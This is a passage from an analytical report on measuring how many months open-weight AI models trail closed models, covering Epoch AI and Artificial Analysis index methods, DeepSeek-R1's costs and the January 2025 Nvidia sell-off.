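Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covered only scores that open-weight models had already reached. It measured the distance between the open-weight and closed curves at each of those scores and got an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The best open-weight score was still that of R1-0528, from May. By the end of October, o1 had been ahead of it for over ten months. If R1-0528 and o1 count as tied, o3 had still been ahead for six and a half months. Epoch AI cautioned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because newer open-weight models did not yet have enough results for a score. Its later table supports this, with Qwen3-235B already well above R1-0528 in July 2025. Even so, the 3.5-month average is a poor guide to the lag on the day Epoch AI published it.

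The May 2026 version avoids most of the problem. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and calculated how long ago the closed frontier was last at a level that model could match. This daily count includes gaps that are slow to close, even while they are still open.

Other trackers measure the lag only on the days when an open-weight model sets a record. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) follows 324 open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index and plots the 23 that beat every earlier one. The latest in the June 2026 data was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came 3.4 months after GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach its score. Since the lag grows until the next record, this rule gives lower numbers than a daily average. If records come two months apart, the difference is about one month. The 3.4-month lag also doesn't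 reflect how far closed models had advanced by then. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

The lag can also be measured by score thresholds. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test, and measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given accuracy and an open-weight model doing so. This yields several measurements from one test, but the study warns that it extrapolates from very little data.

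Thresholds and records both favour lucky results, because benchmark scores contain some chance. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so the best closed score tends to benefit more from luck. As a rough calculation, scaling01's 90% interval for K3 on Epoch AI's index implies a standard error of about 1.3 points. If a tester ran ten closed models and three open-weight ones, all equally able and with independent errors, the best closed score would on average be about 0.9 points higher. At a gain of 14 points a year, that is a spurious lag of about three and a half weeks.

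For today's frontier, the forward-looking lag has to be a forecast. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index at 161 and extended the Chinese trend line, which reaches that score on 7 March 2027. The resulting lag is 11 months, with a 90% band of roughly 9 to 14, while the same field's backward-looking lag was about five months. The trend lines of Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave less than nine months. By November 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview's launch, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, on the composite index that Raschka uses. That result makes 11 months look long, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which was made on Epoch AI's index, where K3 had also looked weaker.

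These forecasts are sensitive to the slopes of the fitted trends. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model completes half the time, and found a lag of 4.4 months. The fitted horizons doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. If those trends continued, the lag would shrink by 1.6 months with each doubling, and open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 15 months. The blogger scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index also cross in late 2027, but those for Epoch AI's index never cross.

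### Test conditions

In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.0 without thinking and 142.4 with 32,000 thinking tokens. The 4.4-point difference equals almost four months of progress at the frontier's rate. R1-0528, released four months before Sonnet 4.5, scores 139.6, which is above Sonnet 4.5's score without thinking but below its score with thinking. More thinking does not always raise the score. GPT-5 scored 150.0 at medium effort and 148.5 at high, though the drop is more likely noise than a real loss of ability. Comparing an open-weight model at full effort with a closed model at a lower setting usually shortens the measured lag, and this mistake is easy to make when the scores come from different testers.

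The harness, meaning the prompts, tools and retries around the model, matters most for long tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla used results from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work on which the company vals.ai runs every model in the same harness. GLM-5.2 scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.7 and roughly four points below Opus 4.8. Using a common harness is the fairest way to compare models, but it leaves out the software that closed developers build for their own products. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of tools such as Claude Code, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their composite. For a customer choosing a complete product, a common harness probably makes the lag look shorter than it is.

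Open-weight models can also score too low because of how they are hosted, a risk that closed models mostly avoid. Many testers, especially those with unpublished questions, rent a copy from a third-party host that promises not to keep their data. The host sets up the model itself, and a small error or a less precise number format can lower the score without any visible fault. For example, NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a set of deployment recipes, stores the model's working memory in 16-bit numbers on H200 chips and 8-bit numbers on GB200 chips. The difference may be harmless, but a tester who rents a hosted copy may not know which format it uses.

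Degraded hosting makes open-weight models look worse and so lengthens the measured lag, by an unknown amount. Epoch AI's tables list some models separately by host, but the two entries for Kimi K2.5, one of them on the service Fireworks, have the same index score. Cloutier and colleagues avoided unknown hosts by serving open-weight models themselves, with the software and hardware in use at release and the settings from the model card. This could preserve bugs that engineers later fixed, so it is a better measure of what users had at launch than of what the weights can do.

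Cost per task can reverse the comparison. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but that much of the progress on hard benchmarks required costlier models. GLM-5.2 ran Terminal-Bench at less than a fifth of Opus 4.7's cost per test. At the rates in *The Price of Progress*, prices take 8 to 12 months to fall that far, so someone with a fixed budget could reasonably regard GLM-5.2 as ahead. scaling01 draws the opposite conclusion from efficiency, because K3 is very large and needs more reasoning than the American models for the same result. The first comparison uses the price a customer pays, which includes the developer's profit margin, while the second uses the computation a developer needs. Only the computation bears on who is ahead technically, and closed developers rarely publish it.

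### Downloadable and runnable

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Kargwal reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) for efficient use. NVIDIA's recipes use 32 H200 chips or 16 GB200 chips to run one copy. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports 118 tokens a second per user on 16 newer GB300 chips, and 370 with a technique that drafts several tokens at once. The cloud company Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 older H100 chips, which the official instructions did not list, at a cost of $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use.

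A company or a government can pay that, and others can rent K3 by the token from a host, as they would a closed model. Most individuals can't run it. In its report, Mozilla described K3 as open but not runnable by most who hold it. On Mozilla's chart, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 40, about 23 below. In yaroslavvb's June data, GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach 51, so the best single-server model of September 2026 was probably about six months behind the closed frontier.

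In August 2025, Epoch AI studied the strictest version of the rule, which counts only models that run on a single top-end gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090 at under $2,500. It found that these models matched the closed frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data include a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 29 July 2025, which scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, against 52 for o1, then nearly eight months old. The small model still trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, at 71% against 75%, and in users' votes on LMArena. Epoch AI added that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

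The lag on consumer hardware may be getting longer for the largest models. AI Engineer (2026) summarised a talk in which Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 around late 2027. GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. If Osman is right, the lag will be about 20 months, compared with 6 to 12 months in 2025. He called his forecast conservative, but it is one speaker's guess.

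The sizes below mostly come from single cases, and they overlap, so they cannot simply be added up.

| Choice | Effect on the lag | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Start the clock at a closed model's announcement instead of its release | Longer | 117 days for o3 |
| Start it at the end of training | Longer | 218 days for GPT-4, perhaps 114 for Mythos, less any wait on the open-weight side |
| Stop it when the weights appear instead of at first access | Longer | 11 days for Kimi K3 |
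| Compare with the full o1 instead of o1-preview | Shorter | 84 days for R1 |
| Require a match on a composite score instead of mathematics | Longer | 128 days, from R1 to R1-0528 |
| Measure from the next closed model below instead of above | Longer | 28 days for Kimi K3, 96 for R1-0528 |
| Count statistical near-ties as matches | Shorter | About 2 months on Epoch AI's index |
| Average only the gaps that have closed | Shorter | Possibly 3 months or more in October 2025 |
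| Measure only on days when an open-weight model sets a record | Shorter | About half the time between records |
| Test more closed models than open-weight ones | Longer | Under a month |
| Run the closed model with little or no thinking | Shorter | Almost 4 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Use a faulty third-party host for the open-weight model | Longer | Unknown |
| Require the model to run on one gaming card | Longer | A total lag of 6 to 12 months in August 2025 |

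## The January 2025 reaction to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and technology stocks fell sharply a week later. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, closed down 16.9% on 27 January. Reuters (2025) reported during the day that the company was on track to lose roughly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in Wall Street's history. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* gives the loss at closing as $593 billion, while *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gives it as $589 billion. Both figures are more than double the previous record, which Nvidia set in September 2024.

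Companies that supply AI developers with chips and power lost the most. The chipmaker Broadcom fell 17.4%, according to TRT World's *Trump positive about DeepSeek*, while Microsoft fell only 2.1% and Alphabet 4.2%. Choe (2025) reported in *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut* (Associated Press) that most US stocks rose that day. But Constellation Energy, which planned to restart a nuclear plant to power Microsoft's data centres, fell 20.8%. Investors seem to have worried more about demand for chips and electricity than about the American companies that build AI models.

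Investors had little new technical information to act on by Monday, January 27. R1's weights and paper had been public for a week, and DeepSeek's cost figure for about a month. But public attention had grown, and DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much interest partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning.

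News reports that week described a threat to American dominance, though most did not say that the US had lost its lead. AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) said the model could threaten that dominance, and Fortune (2025) said DeepSeek's success was undermining the "perceived dominance" of US firms. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" and welcomed the prospect of getting the same result for less money. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, said that if DeepSeek's method really was better, the world might need fewer chips, power stations and large data centres. He also told the Associated Press that the news could be overstated.

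### The six-million-dollar figure

Much of the alarm rested on the claim that DeepSeek had built R1 for about $6 million. The number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published a month before R1. It is the cost of training V3, the chat model whose base version became R1's starting point. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

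DeepSeek did not publish R1's own cost until September 2025, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The two documents together give the following bill:

| Stage | H800 chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
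| V3: tuning as a chat model | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the supervised training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

People who said that R1 cost $6 million were therefore citing the cost of its base model, V3, but their figure was close to the combined cost of the two. R1's own training added $294,000, about 5% of V3's cost. In September, the subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news report, made the opposite error and put the cost of making the model at $300,000. The article itself says that this was in addition to about $6 million for the base model.

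Comparisons with American spending were more misleading. As late as April 2026, The National's *Will DeepSeek's new AI model crash Nvidia's $5tn party?* compared DeepSeek's $6 million with more than $6 billion at OpenAI. DeepSeek's figure covers only chip time for the final training runs. It excludes salaries, overheads and experiments, including earlier trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on a different type of chip. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion, though he could not be certain they were true. If they were, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 were about 4% of the total.

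Other people suspected DeepSeek of understating even the narrow figure. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* tested it with a standard rule: training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and saw 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}.$$

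The training run would have used about 23% of the computing capacity of DeepSeek's 2,048 chips over the 55 days it took. Epoch AI found this unimpressive and concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result using general formulas, which predicted 2.5 million chip hours for V3, compared with the 2.8 million reported.

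Before DeepSeek published the figure, Epoch AI also guessed that R1's reinforcement learning had cost about $1 million, more than three times the actual cost. Epoch AI had assumed about 65,000 attempts per training step, but DeepSeek used 512. The cost guess was off by a much smaller factor than the assumed number of attempts, so DeepSeek's chips must have been much less busy during this phase than Epoch AI assumed.

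These checks make the reported hours plausible, but no outsider has audited them. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, questions the *Nature* paper's claims about cost-efficiency and calls for independent audits of such work. The request is reasonable because every entry in the table comes from DeepSeek itself.

### Cheaper training was already the trend

Amodei's reply to the cost claim deserves some caution because he is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with DeepSeek. He had also called for stronger US controls on chip exports to China a few weeks earlier, and he wrote the essay mainly to defend those controls.

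He argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He estimated that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold each year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost three to four times less to train by late 2024. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he estimated would halve the expected cost again, so a training cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been normal.

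Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means between $20 million and $50 million, V3's $5.6 million was four to nine times cheaper, which is roughly what he expected. But his fourfold annual rate was a guess. His team's 2020 estimate was a gain of 1.68 times a year from better algorithms alone. At that rate, by the same reasoning, V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper, which would put it ahead of the trend.

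*The Price of Progress* tracks the prices users pay, not training costs, and those prices fell faster than fourfold a year. Amodei's own example was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price.

V3 looks more exceptional beside Meta's open-weight models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Llama 3.1 405B performed no better than V3 despite using 30.84 million GPU-hours, about eleven times as many, on better chips. This is partly because Meta's models were less efficient than they could have been. Epoch AI noted that Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's architectural improvements, most of which DeepSeek had developed during 2024. On balance, V3 was an unusually efficient model that continued an existing trend, and DeepSeek had documented most of the savings before the January sell-off in Nvidia shares.

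### Demand for chips

Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling" and argued that developers would spend the savings from more efficient training on better models. Jacobsen's fear that the world might need fewer chips would make sense if they only wanted to build models of the same ability for less. In Amodei's illustration, $10 million buys a model that solves 40% of important coding tasks, and $100 million buys one that solves 60%. An idea that doubles efficiency halves both prices, but he said a more capable model is worth so much more that companies typically end up spending more on training.

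In response, Nvidia called DeepSeek's work a "perfect example of Test Time Scaling", meaning the gain from using more computation per question, which o1's scores had already shown. On this view, reasoning models need many chips both during and after training, though Nvidia had an interest in saying so. DeepSeek also wanted more chips, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that money had never been its problem, but the ban on shipments of advanced chips was.

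Nvidia regained the lost market value within weeks, according to Realtid's *Ett enda bolag dominerar historiens tio största börskrascher*, a Swedish article from May 2026. The company was worth $5.06 trillion at the close on 24 April 2026, up from about $3.5 trillion before the crash. DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model the same day. The National reported that DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on Huawei's chips, which poses a different threat to Nvidia because Chinese developers may buy their chips elsewhere.

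Share prices are a poor measure of chip demand because they also reflect interest rates, competition and investors' moods. In November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 9.26% in a day, their worst fall since the DeepSeek crash, leaving them down for the year (Sen, 2026, *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock*). Still, for at least 15 months, cheap Chinese models had not shrunk Nvidia's business as predicted.

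### The American lead

R1 matched a line of models that OpenAI had introduced four months earlier, and OpenAI had announced the next model, o3, a month before R1 came out. The United States still led in January 2025, but by less time than many people had assumed.

Estimates at the time put the American lead at more than four months. Epoch AI compared V3 with the leading American developers' models and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind. Amodei wrote that V3 came close to US models that were seven to ten months older. Both estimates were based on V3, a base model, whereas R1's 130-day lag behind o1-preview was in reasoning.

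Amodei also argued that the lag was shorter in reasoning because developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning in this way, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought large gains. For a short time, any company with a strong base model could therefore produce a good reasoning model. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The $294,000 cost that DeepSeek later published for R1 fits well with his claim that small budgets could bring large gains. The evidence on whether the crossover point passed quickly is mixed, because estimates of the lag for 2026 disagree.

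R1 seemed to stand out more for its price than for its ability. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin. It suspected that o1 was still slightly better overall, since developers tend to publish benchmarks that favor their own models, but considered R1 better value for money.

The episode also became evidence in the dispute over export controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that V3 shows that controls cannot fully stop a country from building models near the frontier. Amodei agreed that DeepSeek had come close, but denied that the controls had failed. In his view, officials had never designed them to block a few tens of thousands of chips, and H800s were legal to sell to China until October 2023. He thought the controls would matter when training required millions of chips.

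### The claim that R1 was a copy

Some people made the opposite mistake and dismissed R1 as a copy of OpenAI's work. According to Scientific American, media reports in January suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. The article describes no evidence for this, and Amodei took no position on whether it was true.

DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model's training data included AI-generated text from the web. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure of DeepSeek's claim, but he thought replications by other labs showed that the method probably worked without OpenAI's examples.

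R1-Zero is the best evidence against the copying claim, because its reinforcement learning gave it no worked examples to imitate. Its habits of reasoning also developed gradually. DeepSeek's researchers found that words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its output during training. The word "wait", which often marks a second thought, was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. A model fine-tuned on o1's reasoning would probably have picked up such words almost at once. DeepSeek would also have struggled to obtain that reasoning, because OpenAI kept it hidden.

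This evidence is limited, partly because only DeepSeek observed the training run. Its denial covers reasoning examples, but R1 also learned from about 200,000 general examples that DeepSeek had previously used to tune V3. DeepSeek has not published the origin of those examples. OpenAI's answers could have influenced R1's conversational style without teaching it mathematics. Nobody can rule this out, but it would not explain R1-Zero's strong results in mathematics.

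Amodei's essay did not mention R1-Zero. A reader commenting on the copy on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, quoted the ARC Prize team's view that R1-Zero was "significantly more important than R1" and asked whether he had played it down on purpose. Amodei described R1 as a replication of o1 that was much less interesting than V3 as engineering. That may be true for a company that already knew how to train reasoning models, but the commenter had a point, because everyone else learned from R1-Zero that reinforcement learning on a good base model was enough to produce strong mathematical reasoning.

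On 21 January, before the stock market fell, the Interconnects newsletter post *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called R1 a true replication of o1 and focused on the recipe. Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the *Nature* referees, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which let others verify and improve its algorithms. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model there, and Sun thought it might have inspired almost all of that year's research on reinforcement learning in language models.

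## Composite indexes of overall capability

The January 2025 comparisons of R1 with o1 rested on a handful of tests, and each model led on about half of them. A composite index combines many tests into one score per model, so progress in open and closed models can be compared with one curve each. The scores depend on which tests the index includes and how much each one counts. In 2026, the indexes put the best open-weight models between one and seven months behind closed models, and they differ on whether the lag has shrunk since R1.

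### How an index turns test scores into one number

A plain average of test scores breaks down over several years. Old tests become too easy to separate the leading models, new tests appear, and few models take all of them. Item response theory, which psychologists use to score school and aptitude tests, gets around this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test on the same scale. In its common two-parameter form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

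$$p_{mb}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(\theta_m-d_b)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose two models have abilities of 150 and 142, and $a_b$ is 0.1 for three invented benchmarks:

| Benchmark difficulty | Model X (ability 150) | Model Y (ability 142) | Difference |
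|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| 130 | 88% | 77% | 11 points |
| 150 | 50% | 31% | 19 points |

The same 8-point difference in ability produces nearly equal scores on the easy test and a large gap on the hard one. The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate ability from a score, so 31% on the hard test gives an ability of $150+\ln(0.31/0.69)/0.1\approx142$. A researcher could therefore compare models X and Y even if X had taken only the middle test and Y only the hard one, as long as enough other models had taken both tests.

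Because the difficulties aren't known in advance, the fitting procedure estimates them together with the abilities and slopes to find the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. The units are arbitrary, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index's weak point is its assumption that a model has a single ability. If model Y scored 88% on the middle test because that test was about programming, and 31% on the hard one because that test was about science, the first score would imply an ability of 150 and the second 142. The index would put Y between the two, and closer to 150 if more of the index's tests were about programming.

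### Epoch AI's estimates since 2023

The October 2025 study by Epoch AI goes back to January 2023, and the lag varied widely over that period. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and open-weight developers took about 14 months to match it with DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, close enough to count as a tie. The gap nearly closed in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was level with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It widened again when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

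The gap closed partly because the best closed models had barely improved. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. Cloutier and colleagues attribute the pause to OpenAI's decision to use GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A lag of the same number of months therefore now corresponds to a larger score gap. When DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024, it was only about 3 points below the closed frontier but 14 months behind it. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, the best open-weight model was nearly 11 points below the frontier but only about five months behind.

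Published averages hide variation in the gap. The average gap was 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025 (90% confidence interval 0 to 14), and Epoch AI found a gap of 8 points from January to May 2026 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). The second interval lies inside the first, so the two studies are weak evidence that the gap grew.

### Checking the four months

Epoch AI estimated a four-month lag for early 2026, without an interval. That is well short of the nearly seven months implied by the 8-point gap. The scores published with the May study help explain the difference. The table below counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model only if it scores at least as high. Each open-weight model's lag runs from the last day on which the closed frontier was no higher than its score.

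| Best open-weight model in the study period | ECI, May 2026 | Dates | Last day the closed frontier was no higher | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 1–26 January | 15 April 2025, the day before o3 | 261 to 286 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 27 January–19 April | 6 August 2025, the day before GPT-5 | 174 to 256 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 20 April–28 May | 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro | 154 to 192 days |

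(Z.ai's GLM-5.1 overtook Kimi K2.5 on 7 April, but its 149.9 was just short of GPT-5's 150.0, so including it changes nothing.)

The strict lag averages 214 days, or seven months, over the 148 days. Epoch AI gives six months for its own version of the strict rule, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Both are well above the headline figure. Seven months is close to the eight that CAISI, the US government centre, reported on 1 May using its own index.

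Most of the difference between seven months and four must come from ties, which Epoch AI's headline rule counts as matches. The average falls to 3.8 months if DeepSeek-V3.2 counts as level with o3-pro, Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 Pro, and Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5.2 Pro. These ties are a guess, but they reproduce the headline figure. Each one treats models 1.7 to 2.6 points apart as level. The rule also favours models with few test results, because their scores vary more when the benchmark results are resampled, so they come out ahead by chance more often.

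Four months is therefore best read as the shortest lag that the data allow. The strict rule overstates the lag, though by less. Kimi K2.5 beat o3-pro by 0.09 points. If it had fallen just short, the lag under this rule would have been 58 days longer for nearly three months of the study period.

The scores also change as new results come in. On the September 2026 scores, the average gap over the same five months is about 9 points instead of 8, and the strict lag is 6.7 months. Epoch AI now gives each model a single score, whatever its thinking setting, whereas in October 2025 it scored the settings separately.

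The September scores confirm that Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to pass o3. Kimi K2 Thinking had come close in November 2025, at 146.1 against o3's 147.1, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had come closer in December, at 146.5.

### Two indexes, two trends

Raschka measured the lag on a different scale. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its main Intelligence Index from one version to the next, so he used its Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time. He took the day each model's weights became public and looked back to the first day when a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 130, Kimi K3 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. (Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.)

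The next table applies the same rule to Epoch AI's ECI scores of 1 September 2026 for a selection of open-weight record holders. It also gives each model's score gap to the best closed model on the day of its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after 1 September.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | First closed model with that ECI score | Lag on the ECI | Score gap on the ECI | Lag on the Progress Index |
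|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 days | 1.0 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1 | 34 days | 3.0 | 130 days |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | o1 | 162 days | 5.1 | – |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | 25 July 2025 | o3 | 100 days | 2.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | o3 | 229 days | 6.6 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 days | 6.9 | – |
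| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 140 days | 7.7 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days | 7.6 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 days | 10.5 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 144 days | 5.2 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | – | – | – | 64 days |

On the Progress Index, the lag has halved since R1, but on the ECI, every lag in 2026 is at least four times as long as R1's.

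R1 accounts for much of this disagreement. On the Progress Index, o1-preview scores level with R1 or above it, so R1's lag is counted from o1-preview's release in September 2024. On the ECI, R1 scores about 4 points above o1-preview and 3 below o1, so its lag is counted only from o1's release in December. DeepSeek's own figures help explain the different rankings, since R1 was far ahead of o1-preview on the AIME mathematics exam but slightly behind it on GPQA's science questions. If o1-preview had scored level with R1 on the ECI, R1's lag there would also be 130 days, close to Kimi K3's 144, and the ECI lag would look flat from R1 to K3.

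The score gap between open-weight and closed models was 1 point in July 2024, 3 points when R1 came out, and 10.5 points by June 2026. Kimi K3 then halved it. This sudden drop makes it hard to fit a smooth trend, and any average over 2026 depends on whether it includes the weeks after K3's release.

Raschka's figures also look shorter than Epoch AI's because he measured them on release days. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on 27 July. If no other open-weight model overtook it on the Progress Index before K3.1 Pro, the lag had grown to 194 days by 3 November, averaging about 145 days, or nearly five months, over that period. K3.1 Pro's lag started at 64 days and grows in the same way. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader.

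### Kimi K3 on several indexes

Kimi K3 best shows how the choice of index affects the measured lag, because several groups scored it within a few weeks. Each lag below is the time from the release of the first closed model with the same score to Kimi K3's launch on 16 July 2026. The blogger scaling01 published the figure for the Intelligence Index. The closed models in the first two rows are inferred from release dates.

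| Index | First closed model at K3's level | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 37 days (1.2 months) |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 84 days (2.8 months) |
| ECI, 1 September 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 133 days (4.4 months) |

The lag estimates from the two Artificial Analysis indexes differ by more than six weeks. K3 scored above Fable 5 on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues built, which implies little or no lag.

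Using a preliminary score, scaling01 estimated K3's lag on the ECI at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI later gave K3 a score of 157.3, which leaves that range unchanged, so the longer lag on the ECI was not caused by early data. K3 is 133 days behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the next closed record above it, and 161 days behind GPT-5.3 Codex, the closed record below it. Interpolating between them gives a lag of 4.9 months.

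This figure is still imprecise, because the 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the closed models' scores held fixed, the bottom of that interval would put K3 level with models from December 2025, a lag of 7.1 months. The top would give a lag of 2.8 months, the same as the Progress Index.

The indexes give fairly similar results for K3 and recent closed models. The ECI puts K3 0.4 points below Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, and the dates behind scaling01's figures imply that the Intelligence Index puts it just above Opus 4.8. The indexes differ on older models. On the ECI, OpenAI reached the level of Opus 4.8 nearly three months before Anthropic did, with GPT-5.4 Pro, an enhanced version of GPT-5.4. K3 scored between GPT-5.4 (156.5) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6). If OpenAI's Pro models are left out, the first closed model at K3's level on the ECI is GPT-5.5, as on the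 Progress Index, and the lag drops from more than four months to the same 84 days. This report counts GPT-5.4 Pro as part of the frontier because OpenAI offered it to the public.

The choice of tests and their weights can also change the measured lag between open-weight and closed models. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 60% on programming tasks and 40% on knowledge questions, while an older closed model scores 50% and 55%. If programming makes up 70% of the index, the open-weight model leads by 54 to 51.5. If it makes up 30%, the open-weight model trails by 46 to 53.5, and its lag is at least the time since the older closed model came out. The weights are explicit in a weighted average but harder to see in an index built with item response theory, where they depend on which benchmarks have published scores and on the slopes that the fitting procedure gives them.

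### SemiAnalysis's three eras

Cloutier and colleagues argue against using a single index over several years because each benchmark is specific to its period. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use a different set of tests for each. For each test, they set the era's best result to 100, scale the other models to it, and take an equal-weight average. Because of this scaling, if the best model gets 90% on one test and 30% on another, an extra percentage point on the second is worth three times as much.

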